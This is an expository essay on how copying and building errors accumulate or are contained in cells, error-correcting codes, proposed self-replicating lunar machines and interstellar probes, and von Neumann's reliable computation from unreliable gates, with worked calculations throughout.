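An enzyme called DNA polymerase builds a new strand along the old one, matching A with T and G with C. A wrong letter fits badly, so it usually drifts away before the enzyme can attach it. If the enzyme does attach it, the poor fit slows the next step, which leaves time to cut the letter off and try again, a correction called *proofreading*. Later, in *mismatch repair*, other proteins scan the finished DNA for mismatched pairs and cut out a stretch of the new strand, and a polymerase fills the gap.

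A mismatch alone doesn't show which of its two letters is wrong, so mismatch repair needs a way to tell the old strand from the new one. In *E. coli*, the old strand carries chemical tags that the new one lacks for a short time after copying, and the repair proteins cut only the untagged strand. If they miss the mismatch, the next round of copying gives one daughter cell a matched pair that contains the error, which later checks for mismatches can't find.

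These are rounded textbook error rates, and they vary between organisms and kinds of error:

| After this stage | Error rate per letter | Errors in a copy of 4.6 million letters | Eigen's length limit at s = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter matching | 1 in 100,000 | 46 | 69,000 |
| Proofreading | 1 in 10 million | 0.46 | 6.9 million |
| Mismatch repair | 1 in a billion | 0.005 | 690 million |

If every letter mattered, matching alone couldn't maintain the *E. coli* genome, but matching and proofreading together could. This leads to Eigen's paradox about the origin of life. A blueprint has to be long to describe proofreading enzymes, but without proofreading it can't stay that long. Papastavrou and colleagues suggest a gradual solution, in which slightly more accurate copying allows a slightly longer ribozyme, which can then evolve to copy more accurately.

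Checking takes time and energy. The polymerase sometimes cuts off correct letters, and each replacement uses another energy-carrying building block. If proofreading removes 99 per cent of wrong letters and 5 per cent of right ones, it cuts the error rate about a hundredfold and uses about 5 per cent more building blocks. An enzyme that paused longer over each letter would catch more errors, but would also discard more correct letters and take longer to finish. Mismatch repair can replace hundreds of letters to correct one.

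### Why repair stops improving

One explanation for the remaining errors is that removing them would slow the cell's growth too much to be worth the benefit. Lynch, Ackerman and colleagues (2016), in *Genetic drift, selection and the evolution of the mutation rate*, hypothesize instead that natural selection mainly improves copying accuracy until genetic drift stops it. *Genetic drift* means chance changes in how common a variant is, a narrower sense of "drift" than the one used so far.

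Lynch (2012), in *The Population-genetic Environment*, places this *drift barrier* where the advantage of a lower mutation rate falls below 1/(2Ne). Ne is the effective population size, the size of an idealised population in which chance would have the same influence. Suppose a better repair enzyme prevents one fatal mutation in every 100,000 offspring, an advantage of 0.00001. In a population with an Ne of 10,000, the barrier is 0.00005, so chance outweighs the advantage and the better enzyme is about as likely to disappear as a neutral variant. With an Ne of ten million, the barrier is 0.00000005, and selection can easily favour the better enzyme.

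If this is right, species with small populations should copy less accurately. *Drift-barrier hypothesis and mutation-rate evolution* (2012) reports that pattern. Mutation rates fall as effective population size rises. They also fall as the amount of coding DNA rises, since each improvement in accuracy then prevents more errors in that DNA. Some single-celled organisms with large genomes and large populations have lower mutation rates than bacteria. Humans have about 1.2 × 10⁻⁸ mutations per letter per generation, and the single-celled *Tetrahymena* has about 7.6 × 10⁻¹². The human rate is about 1,600 times higher, partly because a human generation involves many rounds of cell division. The evidence is a correlation across species, so it supports the drift barrier without ruling out a role for the time and energy that accurate copying takes.

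### Checksums and error-correcting codes

An engineer doesn't face the drift barrier and can improve accuracy even when doing so makes no measurable difference to reproduction. The simplest tool is a *checksum*, a short number computed from the whole file. The machine recomputes the number from the copy, and if the two differ, it discards the copy and makes another. With a well-designed 256-bit checksum, a random error has about one chance in 10⁷⁷ of passing. A checksum detects errors but can't correct them, so it is useful only while a good copy still exists.

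An *error-correcting code* adds enough extra symbols to rebuild the original from a damaged copy. One wasteful code keeps three copies and takes a majority vote on each symbol. The Hamming (7,4) code adds only three check bits to every four data bits. Each check bit records whether a particular group of three data bits contains an odd or even number of 1s. The groups overlap so that flipping any one of the seven bits makes a different combination of checks fail, which identifies the bit to flip back. If each bit has a one in a thousand chance of flipping, four unprotected bits contain an error about once in 250 copies, while the coded block fails about once in 48,000, when two or more of its bits flip.

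Longer blocks protect data far better. A Reed–Solomon code common in spacecraft uses blocks of 255 eight-bit symbols, 223 for data and 32 for checks, and can correct up to 16 wrong symbols anywhere in the block. If copying corrupts one symbol in a thousand, 223 unprotected symbols have a 20 per cent chance of at least one error. The coded block fails only if 17 or more symbols are wrong, and the probability of that is about one in 10²⁵ if errors are independent. The code needs 14 per cent more storage than the unprotected data.

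Codes have a threshold too. If copying spoils one symbol in ten, the average block contains about 25 wrong symbols and decoding nearly always fails. Errors can also reach the threshold gradually. If machines copied the coded file without decoding it, even one error per thousand symbols per generation would leave the average block with 16 wrong symbols after about 65 generations. Each generation must therefore correct the file and encode it again, much as the telephone repeaters sent out new pulses.

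### Blueprints designed not to evolve

Ellery and Eiben, in *To Evolve or Not to Evolve?*, propose using such codes to prevent self-replicating machines from evolving. Their machines would build infrastructure on the Moon from local materials. If each built two successors per generation, there would be about two million after 13 generations, and Ellery and Eiben want to prevent uncontrolled growth and unwanted changes in form and function. They would keep several copies of each instruction, perhaps five, and protect the blueprint with several layers of codes. The bacterium *Deinococcus radiodurans* survives intense radiation with similar redundancy, keeping four to ten copies of its genome.

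Ellery and Eiben give a typical error rate for spacecraft communications as 10⁻⁶ per bit. They consider 10⁻⁹ routinely achievable and 10⁻¹⁵ desirable for up to a million machines. If a blueprint had a billion bits, a rate of 10⁻⁹ would put about one error in every new machine, while 10⁻¹⁵ would put about one in all million machines combined. The error rate falls exponentially as the resources used to reduce it grow linearly. They acknowledge that a rate above zero may only have "slowed evolution rather than halted it".

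Limiting the number of generations would also limit the opportunities for error. In *Curbing the fruitfulness of self-replicating machines*, Ellery (2022) takes the idea from telomeres, the caps on chromosomes that shorten each time a cell divides. He would give each machine a tail of blank memory cells and have it physically remove one before each replication. The successor inherits the shortened tail, and the line stops replicating when no cells remain.

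Ellery warns that building two successors per generation would require an extra counter, and that a malfunction in it could lead to uncontrolled replication, as in cancer. Selection makes this worse because an error that disables the counter gives a machine more descendants, while most other errors leave it with fewer or about the same number. One such machine in a million could produce most of the later population, so the counter needs stronger protection than the rest of the blueprint.

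A designer could also make every error fatal. Ellery and Eiben cite experiments in Avida, a computer world of self-copying programs, where a program can't evolve if every possible mutation stops it from replicating. They suggest that engineered replicators might be so brittle that they "always mutate into dysfunction". Each new machine could, for example, check its blueprint against a checksum and start only if the two match.

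A checksum that stops a machine from starting with an altered blueprint turns objective loss into functional collapse, which is usually the safer failure, but it can disable many machines. With a billion bits and an error rate of 10⁻⁹ per bit, about 63 per cent of new machines would not start. A lineage with one successor per generation would soon end, while one with three successors would average 1.1 working machines per parent and might just survive. The design works better with an error-correcting code that repairs nearly all errors, leaving the checksum to stop the few that remain. The checker must also work, since a machine with a broken one would accept an altered blueprint.

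### Would replicators keep mutating anyway?

There is an argument that replicators tend to keep a significant mutation rate even when they could copy almost perfectly. A replicator contains smaller replicators, as a genome contains genes, and a change that helps one part spread may not help the whole. Each part gains if the others can change to suit it. As long as no part dominates, the whole can still change somewhat, and even a very low mutation rate should rise towards a level that depends on the environment.

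Genomes offer some support for this. Ellery notes that transposable elements, stretches of DNA that can move or copy themselves to new places, make up about 45 per cent of the human genome and contribute to rapid evolution, genetic instability and cancer.

Natural selection was limited to the copying machinery that organisms already had, while engineers can use error-correcting codes that make near-exact copying possible with few resources. Self-replicating robots don't need random mutations to improve, because a designer can improve them deliberately. Selection can raise a mutation rate only if variants with higher rates first appear, and a good code may prevent them from ever appearing.

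A calculation supports the reply. A one-gigabyte blueprint fills about 4.5 million Reed–Solomon blocks. If a trillion machines copied it in each of a million generations, with one symbol in a thousand going wrong each time, they would produce on average about half a faulty block in total. A few more check symbols per block would make that number many times smaller.

Codes protect less than their supporters sometimes claim. The chance of an error is never exactly zero. A file with as many check symbols as data symbols can survive the loss of half its symbols if the decoder knows which ones are missing, but if the decoder has to find the wrong symbols itself, the guaranteed limit is a quarter. The calculation also assumes independent errors, but a burst of radiation could spoil 17 neighbouring symbols at once. Engineers guard against this by *interleaving*, which scatters the symbols of each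 block across the memory. Interleaving doesn't protect against a faulty decoder, which may corrupt every block it handles.

The drift barrier also applies to the decoder. If an alteration raised the decoder's failure rate from 10⁻²⁵ to 10⁻¹⁵ per block, the altered machines would reproduce practically as well as the others, so selection would barely act against them. Since selection can't maintain such extreme accuracy, the code has to maintain itself. It can, because the blueprint it protects includes the decoder's description, which stays intact as long as each generation builds a sound decoder from it. Changes to the decoder are therefore more likely to come from a construction fault or a deliberate edit than from a copying error.

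Exact copying also preserves bad designs. If the first blueprint gives the machines a harmful objective, no later mutation will weaken it, and natural selection will have no variants to act on. Near-perfect codes therefore make it more important to get the first blueprint right.

### Errors that exact copying leaves untouched

A lineage that copies its software perfectly also copies any mistake in the first version. A checksum won't catch that mistake, because it confirms only that the file hasn't changed. It also won't catch a mistake that a machine makes while revising its own blueprint if the machine then computes a new checksum from the revised file.

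Perfect software can still run on badly built hardware. The proposed lunar machines would use analogue neural networks, circuits whose behaviour depends on the strengths of many connections. Ellery and Eiben would fix these strengths before construction so that the machines couldn't learn anything unplanned. But they recognise that no two circuits come out quite the same, so each one may need some adjustment before it works properly. Identical settings may therefore produce different behaviour, and adjusting each circuit to correct this would mean the settings were no longer identical.

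What a machine learns after construction isn't in its blueprint. If it teaches this to its successors, they may misunderstand it even if they have a perfect copy of the blueprint. An unchanged instruction can also stop serving its purpose when conditions change, just as the cabinetmaker's usual gap was too narrow for the new wood.

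## Errors in building: when worse machines build worse machines

An intact blueprint is of limited use if the machine that reads it keeps getting worse. Every living cell faces this problem, because the machinery that makes its proteins consists largely of proteins.

### Orgel's feedback loop

A cell makes proteins with *ribosomes*, large assemblies that read a working copy of a gene three letters at a time. Each group of three letters, called a *codon*, specifies one amino acid, and the ribosome links the amino acids into a chain in that order. Enzymes load each carrier molecule with the right amino acid, and the carriers bring the amino acids to the ribosome. These enzymes and dozens of the ribosome's parts are themselves proteins.

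Orgel (1963), in *The maintenance of the accuracy of protein synthesis*, pointed out that a wrong amino acid in one of the parts a cell uses to make proteins could make that part less accurate. The next ribosomes would then contain more wrong amino acids and make still more mistakes, until the cell's proteins no longer worked, even if its genes stayed intact. Biologists call such a collapse an *error catastrophe*.

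Harley (1979), in *Aging, Protein Synthesis, and Mistranslation in Cultured Human Cells*, sets out the mathematics. In the 1963 argument, the number of errors, p, grows at a rate proportional to p, so dp/dt = kp. The solution, p = p₀e^(kt), grows exponentially for any positive k. But a cell builds each new ribosome from the gene, so an old ribosome's wrong amino acids aren't copied into the new one and matter only through the extra mistakes they cause.

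Orgel (1970) published a one-page correction under the same title. Counted in generations, it becomes

C(n+1) = R + aC(n)

Here C(n) is the share of wrong amino acids in the machinery of generation n, R is the share that flawless machinery would still get wrong, and a is the number of new errors each existing error causes. If the first machinery is flawless, C(n) = R(1 + a + a² + … + aⁿ⁻¹). If a is below 1, this approaches R/(1 − a), the stable fixed point of a rule with slope a. If a is 1 or more, it grows without limit.

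Suppose R is 0.001. If a is 0.5, the error share settles at 0.2 per cent, only twice what flawless machinery would produce. If a is 1.1, the share is only 1.6 per cent after ten generations but passes 10 per cent after 26. Even an a below 1 can be unsafe. At 0.99, the error share rises towards 10 per cent, and a cell might die long before the share got that high.

The value of a depends partly on how much work the faulty machinery does. Harley notes that the corrected equation allows for this, since proteins with errors may be less productive as well as less accurate. A lineage can benefit when its faulty machines break down completely, because a ribosome that stops makes no faulty proteins, while one that keeps working badly makes many.

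Cells can also lower a by destroying faulty proteins quickly. According to Harley, Orgel thought such molecular defences inadequate and expected selection between cells to provide most of the protection. Cells with runaway errors would die, and the descendants of healthier cells would replace them. Orgel also said he was not proposing a mechanism of ageing, although his idea became famous as a theory of ageing.

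### Two stable error rates

Hoffmann (1974) and Kirkwood and Holliday (1975) modelled how the feedback depends on the properties of the cell's machinery. In these and similar models, as Bedian (1982) summarises them in *The Possible Role of Assignment Catalysts*, a cell above a threshold of accuracy can keep making proteins correctly. But if it starts with enough errors, it can still end up in a second stable state, full of errors.

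The second state can arise because a protein often needs several parts to be right at once. In Bedian's own model, which concerns the origin of the genetic code, a protein works only if it has a suitable amino acid at every critical site. If there are 100 such sites and each is right with probability p, the share of working proteins is p¹⁰⁰, which is 90 per cent when p is 0.999, 37 per cent when p is 0.99, and 0.6 per cent when p is 0.95.

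A small example shows how this produces two stable rates. Suppose a ribosome is sound only if all its 100 critical sites are right. A sound ribosome gets one amino acid in 10,000 wrong, and a faulty one gets 5 per cent wrong. If the overall error rate is e, a share g = (1 − e)¹⁰⁰ of the next ribosomes will be sound. If faulty ribosomes work at a fraction w of the normal speed, their share of all the protein made is

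F = w(1 − g)/(g + w(1 − g))

and the next error rate is 0.0001 + 0.0499F.

When faulty ribosomes work at full speed (w = 1), the error rate rises from 0.01 to 3.7 per cent in four generations and settles near 5 per cent. When they work at a tenth of full speed (w = 0.1), it settles at 0.02 per cent, unless it starts above about 2 per cent, in which case it settles at about 4.6 per cent. At that higher rate, fewer than one ribosome in a hundred is sound, so the faulty ones make most of the protein even though they are slow.

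Dyson (1984), in *Origins of Life*, found the same pattern in a model of catalyst-filled droplets before genes existed. If each position in a molecule has one right building block and ten wrong ones, and a perfect catalyst favours the right one a hundredfold over each wrong one, Dyson's formula gives stable states with about 20 and 80 per cent of the positions right, separated by an unstable state at 50 per cent.

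Dyson called the ordered state "alive" and the disordered one "dead". A droplet usually stays near one of these states, but because it contains a limited number of molecules, a large enough run of chance errors can move it to the other.

### Bacteria forced to make more mistakes

To find out whether errors grow out of control in real cells, biologists needed a way to count them. Flagellin, the protein that makes up the whip-like tails of bacteria, normally contains none of the amino acid cysteine, so any cysteine in it is a mistake. *Mistranslation in E. coli* (1977) describes using radioactive cysteine to measure these mistakes. There were normally about six cysteines in every 10,000 flagellin molecules. If they came from ribosomes misreading two particular codons for another amino acid, arginine, ribosomes misread such a codon about once in 10,000 times. The antibiotics streptomycin and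 neomycin, which make ribosomes misread, greatly increased the amount of cysteine.

Edelmann and Gallant (1977), in *On the translational error theory of aging*, distinguished feedback in which the error rate climbs steadily towards randomness from feedback in which it levels off. When they gave *E. coli* streptomycin, the error rate rose and then levelled off at a higher value. Harley cites a 1979 study by Gallant and Palmer in which high error levels in *E. coli* again did not cause a catastrophe.

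This is good evidence that a was below 1 in those bacteria, at least at the error rates the experiments reached, because the error rate should have kept climbing if a had exceeded 1. Streptomycin disturbs ribosomes for as long as it is present, so it raises R and may also raise a. But the measurement is an average over many cells, and an average can also level off because the worst cells stop growing, as Orgel expected. A growing bacterium also dilutes its old proteins each time it divides, which a cell that has stopped dividing cannot do.

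Bacteria make and tolerate many building errors even without antibiotics. *Translation accuracy in E. coli* puts the error rate per codon at between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000, both for ribosomes misreading the codon and for carriers being loaded with the wrong amino acid. *Global mistranslation increases cell survival under stress in Escherichia coli* estimates that 10 to 15 per cent of the proteins in a growing cell contain at least one wrong amino acid. An error rate of three in 10,000 would give about 11 per cent for proteins 400 amino acids long. At that rate, an *E. coli* ribosome, which contains about 7,500 amino acids, would have two wrong ones on average. Since the species survives with ribosomes like these, most such errors must have little effect on the ribosome's accuracy.

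Harley compared how often young and old human cells put the wrong amino acid in a protein. He starved cultured skin and lung cells of the amino acid histidine, so that their ribosomes more often put another in its place. This substitution changes the protein's electric charge, so the faulty version shows up as a separate spot when an electric field draws the proteins through a gel. Harley then used a computer model to estimate the error rate in cells that had enough histidine, and found it was about 1.1 in 10,000 in both young and old cells.

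Three cell lines altered by the virus SV40 had error rates two to five times those of their unaltered counterparts. These lines were growing in culture, so a higher error rate didn't by itself lead to collapse.

Indirect evidence had been mixed. Cultured cells near the end of their lifespan accumulate enzymes that heat easily destroys, and some biologists took this as a sign of faulty protein. But viruses produced by old cells were not unusually sensitive to heat, even though the cells' own machinery had made the viral proteins. *Translational fidelity and longevity are genetically linked* concludes that many experiments on various organisms don't support the prediction that aged cells make more faulty proteins. *Translation fidelity coevolves with longevity* gives examples, including a liver enzyme from old rats that showed no altered properties.

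Accurate protein synthesis may still matter for ageing. *Premature aging in mice with error-prone protein synthesis* notes that biologists rejected the error catastrophe theory mainly because of theoretical arguments and studies of bacteria, and cites evidence that error rates may rise in ageing mammalian cells in culture. Its finding that error-prone mice age prematurely shows that too many errors can harm an animal. But a high, steady error rate could also cause this harm, so the finding doesn't establish an error catastrophe, in which errors raise the error rate further.

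### Probes that lose a little each time

In *Why is there no von Neumann probe on Ceres?*, Kowald (2016) applies the idea to space probes that build more probes. At 1 per cent of the speed of light, such probes could spread throughout the galaxy in a few million years. They would probably favour large asteroids, which have plenty of material and weak gravity. Yet NASA's Dawn spacecraft visited Vesta and Ceres, the two largest objects in the asteroid belt, and found no sign of a probe.

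In Kowald's explanation, probes deteriorate as they build their successors, even if no bit of their software changes. He calls his model a toy, because nobody knows enough about such machines for a realistic one. A probe's level of function in generation n is

S(n) = qⁿ

with q below 1. The time it takes to build a successor is

T(n) = k/(S(n) − S_d)

where S_d is the level at which building stops. Kowald sets q at 0.95, so each generation loses 5 per cent of its function, and S_d at 0.1. He sets k at 425 so that the first replication takes 500 years.

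After 45 generations, function is below 10 per cent and building stops. If the stars are 5 light years apart, the probes can't get beyond 225 light years. They slow down long before that. Counting 500 years for each trip between neighbouring stars, the first 100 light years take 29,000 years and the next 100 take 114,000. By generation 44, a single replication would take about 90,000 years. Without any deterioration, the probes would cover 225 light years in 45,000 years.

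The result depends heavily on q, for which there is no measurement:

| Function lost per generation | Generations until building stops | Distance with 5-light-year hops |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 45 | 225 light years |
| 1% | 230 | 1,150 light years |
| 0.1% | 2,302 | 11,500 light years |
| 0.01% | 23,025 | 115,000 light years |

The galaxy is about 100,000 light years across, so probes could cross it with a loss of 0.01 per cent per generation.

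The model also leaves out repair. If D is the share of function lost, D = 1 − S, then

D(n+1) = 0.05 + 0.95D(n)

This has the form of Orgel's corrected equation, with R at 0.05 and a at 0.95. Since a is below 1, the loss settles, but at 0.05/(1 − 0.95), which is 100 per cent. If each new probe repairs a fraction r of its lost function, an r of 0.1 keeps function at 69 per cent indefinitely, with a replication time of about 720 years. An r of 0.01 keeps function at about 17 per cent, and replication then takes more than 6,000 years but never stops. The least repair that prevents collapse is about 0.55 per cent of the loss per generation.

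That figure assumes that the repair equipment does not deteriorate. If it deteriorates with the rest of the probe, so that r falls in proportion to S, r must start at about 5.5 per cent, ten times that figure. This is still a modest amount of repair, so the toy model gives little reason to expect that probes must fail.

### Would designers choose a probe that fails?

Kowald accepts that engineers could build a probe that replicates indefinitely, as cells do. He argues that they would never want to, because designers with limited lives and resources would prefer faster replication to accuracy that only benefits distant generations.

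He estimates that intelligent beings live for a few millennia at most, even if they abolish ageing, because disease and accidents would still kill them. Visiting stars 200 light years away takes 40,000 years even when nothing deteriorates, and discoveries and military warnings from stars that far away would be worth less than those from nearby ones. Designers would therefore see no use for probes that last indefinitely.

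This may well describe most projects, but it has to describe every civilisation that ever builds a replicating probe, because one exception could fill the galaxy with probes. People also sometimes plan far beyond their own lives. For example, the radiation limits for the proposed American nuclear waste repository at Yucca Mountain cover a million years. Kowald's argument concerns living designers, so it hardly applies to long-lived institutions or machines that could choose the design themselves.

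If designers cared only about a short time horizon, they would also have much less reason to build replicators. If each generation takes 500 years to travel and 500 years to build, a designer who lived 3,000 years would see about three generations. Kowald answers that replication would require little extra, since a probe that can build telescopes and power stations already has most of what it needs to copy itself. But the probe's accuracy may then also depend on its other purposes, because a good telescope needs accurate parts however long the lineage lasts.

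Accuracy also takes time. A designer who accepts slightly worse parts can reject fewer of them, remove some inspections and use simpler machines, all of which shorten replication. If the parts are too bad, replication slows down again because the equipment made from them works poorly. Replication is therefore fastest at some intermediate accuracy, which Kowald places below the level needed to avoid an error catastrophe.

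Kowald argues for that placement but does not measure it. If poor parts cause enough breakdowns, the fastest design may already be accurate enough to last. Bacteria have evolved under strong pressure to grow quickly, and Kowald says that living cells normally avoid an error catastrophe. *Global mistranslation increases cell survival under stress in Escherichia coli* cites a comparison of natural *E. coli* strains in which one kind of building error was unrelated to how fast the strains made protein or grew. This shows that cells can grow quickly and still stay accurate enough to last. But selection has removed every line of cells that failed, whereas a probe designer might accept a line that failed later.

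In reply to worries about blueprint errors, Ellery and Eiben argue that extra resources reduce them exponentially. This doesn't settle whether errors in hardware can be contained, because a worn bearing has no equivalent of the few extra check symbols that can protect a file.

Designers could also spread probes across the galaxy in fewer generations. Kowald's probes stop at every star, but they could skip most of them. With hops of 2,500 light years, probes could cross the galaxy in 45 generations, taking about 11 million years at the same speed. Each hop would last 250,000 years, and the probe would still have to work on arrival.

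Marinko (2026), in *A Metallurgist's Doubts About Self-Replicating Probes*, gives reasons to doubt that a probe would keep working through a long hop. Over tens of thousands of years, radiation damages materials, diffusion slowly changes solder joints, and metal whiskers grow from tin and zinc. There is almost no experience with machines older than about 50 years, and the systems that repair a probe would age too. Longer hops therefore replace some building errors with wear in transit.

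Marinko also doubts that probes could make all their own parts. A NASA study in 1980 assumed that a self-replicating system could make 90 to 96 per cent of them and get the rest from home. The imported parts include semiconductors, precision bearings and sensors, which are the hardest to make. If probes can't replace these, replication stops when the supply runs out, however accurately they build everything else. A reader of Marinko's article suggested sending factories from star to star that build probes incapable of replicating. Such a factory could use its original precision tools at each stop, so errors in its products wouldn't compound, although the tools would still wear out.

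An asteroid belt without probes is equally compatible with probes that deteriorate, probes that nobody can build, and a galaxy in which nobody tried to build them, so we can't use it to choose a value of q.

### Frog cells that built smaller offspring

In one physical system, offspring did get worse in roughly this way. In *Kinematic self-replication in reconfigurable organisms*, Kriegman and colleagues (2021) let cells from early frog embryos form spheres of about 3,000 cells, which grew tiny beating hairs and began to swim. Placed in a dish with about 60,000 loose frog cells, the spheres pushed some of these into piles. Piles of at least 50 cells could develop into swimming offspring, which could gather piles of their own if the team supplied more loose cells.

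The process stopped after at most two rounds. Each round produced fewer and smaller offspring, until they were too small to swim and gather cells. The team then used a computer search to find a better shape for the first parents. Parents shaped like a C collected larger piles of cells, and their lineages lasted up to four rounds. But the piles grew into spheres, so the offspring didn't inherit the C shape, and the design improved only the first generation's work.

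The cells' DNA was presumably as good at the end as at the beginning, but the lineage lost size, and a small parent had no way to restore it. For example, if each offspring had a fifth as many cells as its parent, a sphere of 3,000 cells would be followed by spheres of 600, 120 and 24, and the last would be below the limit. Making the first offspring five times larger would add just one generation. The lineage would last only if a small parent could build offspring larger than itself, perhaps by gathering cells for longer.

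### Parts that snap into place

Machines assembled from standard parts can avoid passing on much of the builder's inaccuracy. Suppose a robot places blocks with a typical error of 1 millimetre, and each joint pulls a block into position if it arrives within 3 millimetres. The robot misses about one placement in 370, but it can detect that the block has not locked and try again. When the block locks, the joint determines its final position, regardless of the robot's error.

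If wear doubles the robot's error to 2 millimetres, it misses about 13 per cent of placements, and at 5 millimetres it misses 55 per cent. Building takes longer, but the finished machine is just as accurate, so a worse robot can still build a good successor. In Orgel's equation, a is close to zero for this kind of error. The robot fails only when it can no longer get blocks into their joints, or when it mistakes a loose block for a locked one.

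In *Self-replication from random parts* (2005), Griffith, Goldwater and Jacobson at MIT used the same principle for copying. Electronic tiles floated at random on an air table, and a string of five tiles assembled a copy of itself from loose ones. Chance collisions supplied the parts, and the tiles' programs controlled which ones stayed latched and which were released.

The robots in that experiment used tiles that people had supplied. A lineage that makes its own blocks can still pass on errors through its moulds. The moulds may drift, as the copied steel gauges did, while the blocks still fit each other. Snap-together assembly therefore moves the need for accuracy from the robot to the machines that make the parts.

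### How three rough plates become flat

A machine can make something more accurate than itself, as workshops have shown since at least the nineteenth century. In 1840 the engineer Joseph Whitworth described how to make flat metal plates without a flat plate to start from.

To compare two plates, a machinist coats one thinly with dye and rubs the other against it. The dye marks where they touch, and the machinist scrapes a little metal off these high spots. After enough rounds, the plates fit all over. But they may not be flat, because a plate that bulges in the middle also fits one with a matching hollow.

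With a third plate, this can be ruled out. Let h₁, h₂ and h₃ be the heights of the bulges in the three plates, with a hollow counting as negative. Two plates fit when their heights add up to zero. If every pair fits, then

h₁ + h₂ = 0, h₁ + h₃ = 0 and h₂ + h₃ = 0

Adding the first two equations and subtracting the third gives 2h₁ = 0, so the first plate has no bulge, and neither do the others.

Suppose plate 1 bulges by 10 micrometres. The machinist scrapes plates 2 and 3 until each fits it, leaving a 10-micrometre hollow in each. When placed face to face, plates 2 and 3 touch only near the edges, with a 20-micrometre gap in the middle. The machinist scrapes about the same amount off the edges of both, fits plate 1 to one of them, and starts again. Any remaining bulge shows up in the next round, until it is too small for the dye to reveal. The machinist needs neither a flat plate nor a flat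 scraper to start.

Unlike comparing gauges, the three-plate method works even if all three plates start with the same error. When two plates lie face to face, their bulges add up, so a shared bulge appears twice as large.

All three pairs of plates can still fit perfectly if the plates share the same twist. When each plate has two diagonally opposite corners high and the other two low, turning one plate over onto another places its high corners against the other's low ones. The machinist can expose the twist by rotating one plate a quarter turn, so that high corners meet high corners.

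A lineage of machines could use this method to renew its flat surfaces in every generation, without inheriting a master plate that might drift. It could test a right angle in a similar way, by drawing a line with a set square, flipping the square over and drawing the line again. If the angle is wrong, the two lines diverge by twice the error. These methods can't check size, because three plates can be perfectly flat whether they are 40 millimetres wide or 48. A machine that has to make a 40-millimetre shaft still needs a standard of length.

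## Repair by machinery that is itself unreliable

The three-plate method works with a crude scraper, but it depends on a machinist who reads the dye correctly. A self-replicating machine has to build its own inspectors and repair tools in the same workshop as its other parts, so they have the same kinds of fault. An inspector that makes mistakes then seems to need a second inspector, which needs a third. *The Error Correction Recursion Problem* takes its title from this regress. Cells face it too, since they build their proofreading enzymes from instructions in the DNA that those enzymes check.

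Von Neumann (1952), in *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, showed how the regress can end without a perfect corrector. He treated a machine as a network of *gates*, switches that take in a few yes-or-no signals and put out one. Each gate gives the wrong output with probability e every time it acts, independently of the others. Gates don't build anything, but comparing copies and choosing between them is a computation, so his results apply to the part of a replicator that decides what to repair.

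### A memory that forgets

A single gate can store one bit by feeding its output back into its input. On each cycle it has a chance e of flipping the bit. If P(n) is the probability that the bit is right after n cycles, then

P(n+1) = (1 − e)P(n) + e(1 − P(n))

The last term counts wrong bits that flip back by luck. Subtracting one half from both sides and repeating the step n times gives

P(n) − 1/2 = (1 − 2e)^n × (P(0) − 1/2)

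A bit that is right half the time is no better than a coin toss, so the distance between its probability of being right and one half measures how much of the memory is left. If e is 0.01, 0.98^100, or 13 per cent, of the memory is left after 100 cycles, and the bit is right only 57 per cent of the time. After 1,000 cycles practically nothing is left. Von Neumann stressed that the output has then become irrelevant, which is worse than wrong. If a memory always gave the wrong answer, its user could reverse the answer.

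### Voting with faulty voters

Suppose instead that three lines should carry the same signal, and a gate puts out whatever the majority of them carry. If each line is wrong with probability h, independently, at least two are wrong with probability 3h²(1 − h) + h³, or 3h² − 2h³. The output is wrong if the majority is wrong and the voting gate works, or if the majority is right and the gate fails. Together these cases give

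f(h) = e + (1 − 2e)(3h² − 2h³)

Take e = 0.08 and perfect inputs. The first vote is wrong 8 per cent of the time, because only the voting gate can fail. If three such outputs feed another voting gate, 3h² − 2h³ is 0.018, and the new error chance is 0.08 + 0.84 × 0.018, or 9.5 per cent. Further layers give these percentages:

| Layers of voting | e = 0.08, perfect inputs | e = 0.08, inputs 30% wrong | e = 0.2, perfect inputs |
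|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.0 | 26.1 | 20.0 |
| 2 | 9.5 | 22.2 | 26.2 |
| 3 | 10.1 | 18.6 | 30.2 |
| 5 | 10.5 | 13.5 | 35.4 |
| 10 | 10.7 | 10.8 | 42.1 |

When e is 0.08, good and bad inputs both end up about 10.7 per cent wrong. When e is 0.2, the error rate rises towards 50 per cent even if the inputs are perfect.

The two cases divide at e = 1/6. An error rate of 1/2, which makes the signal no better than a coin toss, is always a fixed point of f, and the slope there is 1.5(1 − 2e). When e is below 1/6, the slope is greater than one, so this fixed point is unstable, and any signal that starts out right more than half the time moves to a lower error rate, near e + 3e² when e is small. For e = 0.01, the error rate settles at about 1.03 per cent, however many layers follow. When e is above 1/6, the slope is less than one and every signal decays towards a coin toss.

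Each layer of voting gates adds errors, but the next layer removes most of them before they build up, so no layer has to correct perfectly. Voting can't push the error chance below e, the error chance of a single gate, because nothing corrects the last gate.

### Computing with bundles of lines

A vote repairs a signal only when all three lines should agree. A gate that computes something takes inputs that may properly differ, so one wrong input can be enough to spoil the output, and its error chance may be as high as e + 3h. Von Neumann therefore put voting gates in front of every computing gate. The error chance then stays at or below h if

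e + 3f(h) ≤ h

This has a solution below one half only if e is less than about 0.73 per cent, and at that limit h is 6 per cent. Keeping h to 2 per cent requires gates with an e of 0.41 per cent.

The construction also needs an impractical number of gates. Each step requires three copies of all the steps before it, so a calculation 160 steps deep needs about 3^160, or 2 × 10^76, times as many gates. Von Neumann estimated that this is somewhat more than the number of electrons in the universe.

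His other method, *multiplexing*, needs fewer components. It replaces each line with a bundle of N lines. A bundle counts as "yes" if at least 93 per cent of its lines are on and as "no" if at most 7 per cent are. Anything in between is a malfunction. The gates compute line by line, so two bundles with 7 per cent of their lines wrong may produce one with 14 per cent wrong. A restoring stage then splits each line into three, shuffles the results and takes a majority in each new group of three. This reduces the share of wrong lines from 14 per cent to about 5, or to just under 6 if the voting gates fail with probability e = 0.005.

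Without the shuffle, the three lines split from one line would meet again at the same voting gate. They would be all right or all wrong, so the vote would change nothing. A memory of 1,000 lines would then act as 1,000 separate memories, each keeping its own errors. Von Neumann suggested a way to shuffle the lines that he thought would work, but he didn't prove it.

He made his detailed calculations for what engineers now call NAND gates, which are off only when both inputs are on. For these, an e of 1.07 per cent or more leaves a fixed minimum risk of malfunction, however large the bundle. At an e of 0.5 per cent, the risk per operation falls steeply with the size of the bundle. These values are a later editor's recalculation from von Neumann's formula, and his own were slightly lower:

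| Lines per bundle | Chance of malfunction per operation |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3 in 100 |
| 5,000 | 6 in a million |
| 10,000 | 3 in 10 billion |
| 20,000 | 9 in 10^19 |

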